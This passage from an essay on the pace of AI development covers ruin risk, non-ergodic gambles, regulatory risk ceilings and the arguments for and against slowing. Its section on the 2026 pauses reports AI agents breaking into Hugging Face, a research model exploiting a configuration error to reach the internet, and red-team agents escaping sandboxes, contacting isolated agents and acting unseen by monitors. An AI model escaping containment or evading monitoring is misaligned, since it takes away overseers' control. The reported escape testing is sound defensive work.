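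The theorem doesn't determine how strict the limit should be for AI or how to enforce it. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that more powerful AI systems had not caused significant harm, and that the 2023 public call for a pause seemed premature in hindsight. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the next month, which is the kind of evidence an adaptive limit should respond to.

### Why averages mislead when ruin is possible

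A small risk of ruin accumulates over repeated use, as it does with a fallible mentor. If each use has a one-in-a-million chance of ruin, the chance of surviving a million uses is 37%, and the chance of surviving ten million is about 0.005%. The average loss per use can make this risk look acceptable. Suppose each use earns 1 and ruin destroys a workshop worth 500,000. The average loss is 0.5 per use, so each use appears to make a profit of 0.5.

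That is correct for a million separate workshops that each use the system once. On average, one of them loses everything, and the others could compensate it from their profits. But a single workshop that uses the system a million times will probably lose everything, including its future earnings, which the calculation left out. If those earnings are worth more than 500,000, ruin costs more than a million, and each further use lowers the expected total.

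The physicist Ole Peters uses a repeated gamble to show a related problem. Each coin toss either raises a player's wealth by 50% or lowers it by 40%. Average wealth grows by 5% per round, but one win and one loss turn 100 into 100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 90. After 100 rounds, players who started with 100 have about 13,000 on average, while the typical player has about 0.52. Only about 14% of players are ahead, and a few very rich ones account for the high average.

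Peters calls such a process non-ergodic because the average over many players differs from what one player experiences over a long time. In reinforcement learning, the word refers to whether an agent can return to earlier states. The gamble has no trap in that sense, because a player always has some chance of winning back the losses.

Economists reply that they don't advise maximising average wealth, because they usually assume that extra money matters less to people the more they have. If a player's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, a win adds 0.41 and a loss subtracts 0.51, so the player declines the gamble. On this view, the gamble is an argument against averaging wealth, but not against averaging satisfaction.

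Both sides can recommend smaller stakes. A player who bets only a quarter of their wealth each round gains 12.5% or loses 10%, and the typical player who starts with 100 has about 186 after 100 rounds. A limited trial reduces the stakes in the same way, unless a single use could cause the whole loss.

The risk of ruin also accumulates under proposals to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the example of limiting each leading company to a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) adds the monthly risks to get a total, *H*, and calculates the probability of catastrophe as 1 − e⁻ᴴ. At 1% a month, the probability is 11% after a year and 26% after 30 months.

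Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both such a ceiling and a delay of at most 12 months, a limit meant to keep a rival from overtaking the leading developer. Without new safety research, the final model in his scenario would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Meeting the ceiling requires halving the danger about 5.8 times. If the company uses all its computing power for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. Development may last at most 30 months. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

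Under one policy that Gan studies, a company does safety research first and then follows its original development schedule. Because computing power keeps growing, a company that starts a year late can follow that schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves more for safety. Even at the lowest productivity for which this policy keeps both promises, it reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years. These figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so they illustrate the trade-off rather than measure it.

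### The pauses of 2026

Developers tried slowing down in 2026 after agents broke out of their test environments. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant for deployment. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

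OpenAI paused frontier model training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. According to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding their activity from its monitors.

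The tests also benefited outsiders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but they released a corrected version only after the discovery.

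The pause produced this information because people used the time to attack their own defences. They could have run the same tests without pausing training, but the models would have kept running behind defences with unknown holes. The tests covered only whether agents could escape, so they don't show that the models became less inclined to try.

There is also evidence that a company's own checks aren't enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

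Eleven days is enough to fix specific flaws, but not to make much general progress on safety. At the rate in Gan's scenario, 11 days of safety research with all of a company's computing power would reduce the danger of later models by about 8%.

### The case against slowing

Delaying a system's deployment postpones its benefits and whatever people would learn from using it. The prospect of regulation can also discourage useful work. Gans cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

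A pause by one company or country may also let a less careful rival take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates the leading country's advantage at four to eight months. Gan distinguishes the danger of creating a stronger model from that of keeping an existing one in use. Slower development means more months in which the existing model can cause harm. It doesn't by itself make the next model safer, so developers have to do enough safety research during the delay to make up for the added exposure.

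Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, questions whether waiting keeps options open. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People die of old age and disease every year, and delay is irreversible for those who die before a cure arrives. Under many of the assumptions he considers, he recommends developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

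Suppose success would give a person 1,000 more years of life, the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and the person has a 1% chance of dying in the next year. Going ahead now gives 800 expected years. If a year of safety work lowers the risk to 18%, waiting gives 0.99 × 820, or about 812 years, so waiting is better. If the work lowers the risk only to 19.5%, waiting gives about 797 years, so going ahead is better. Even on Bostrom's view, the right pace depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk.

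Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mostly favours acceleration, which the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and worries that the race towards superintelligence could kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive now, and he cautions in an online version of the paper that a full judgement would have to include other important factors. If future generations count too, a year's delay is worth accepting for a much smaller reduction in the risk of extinction, because extinction would prevent all of them from living.
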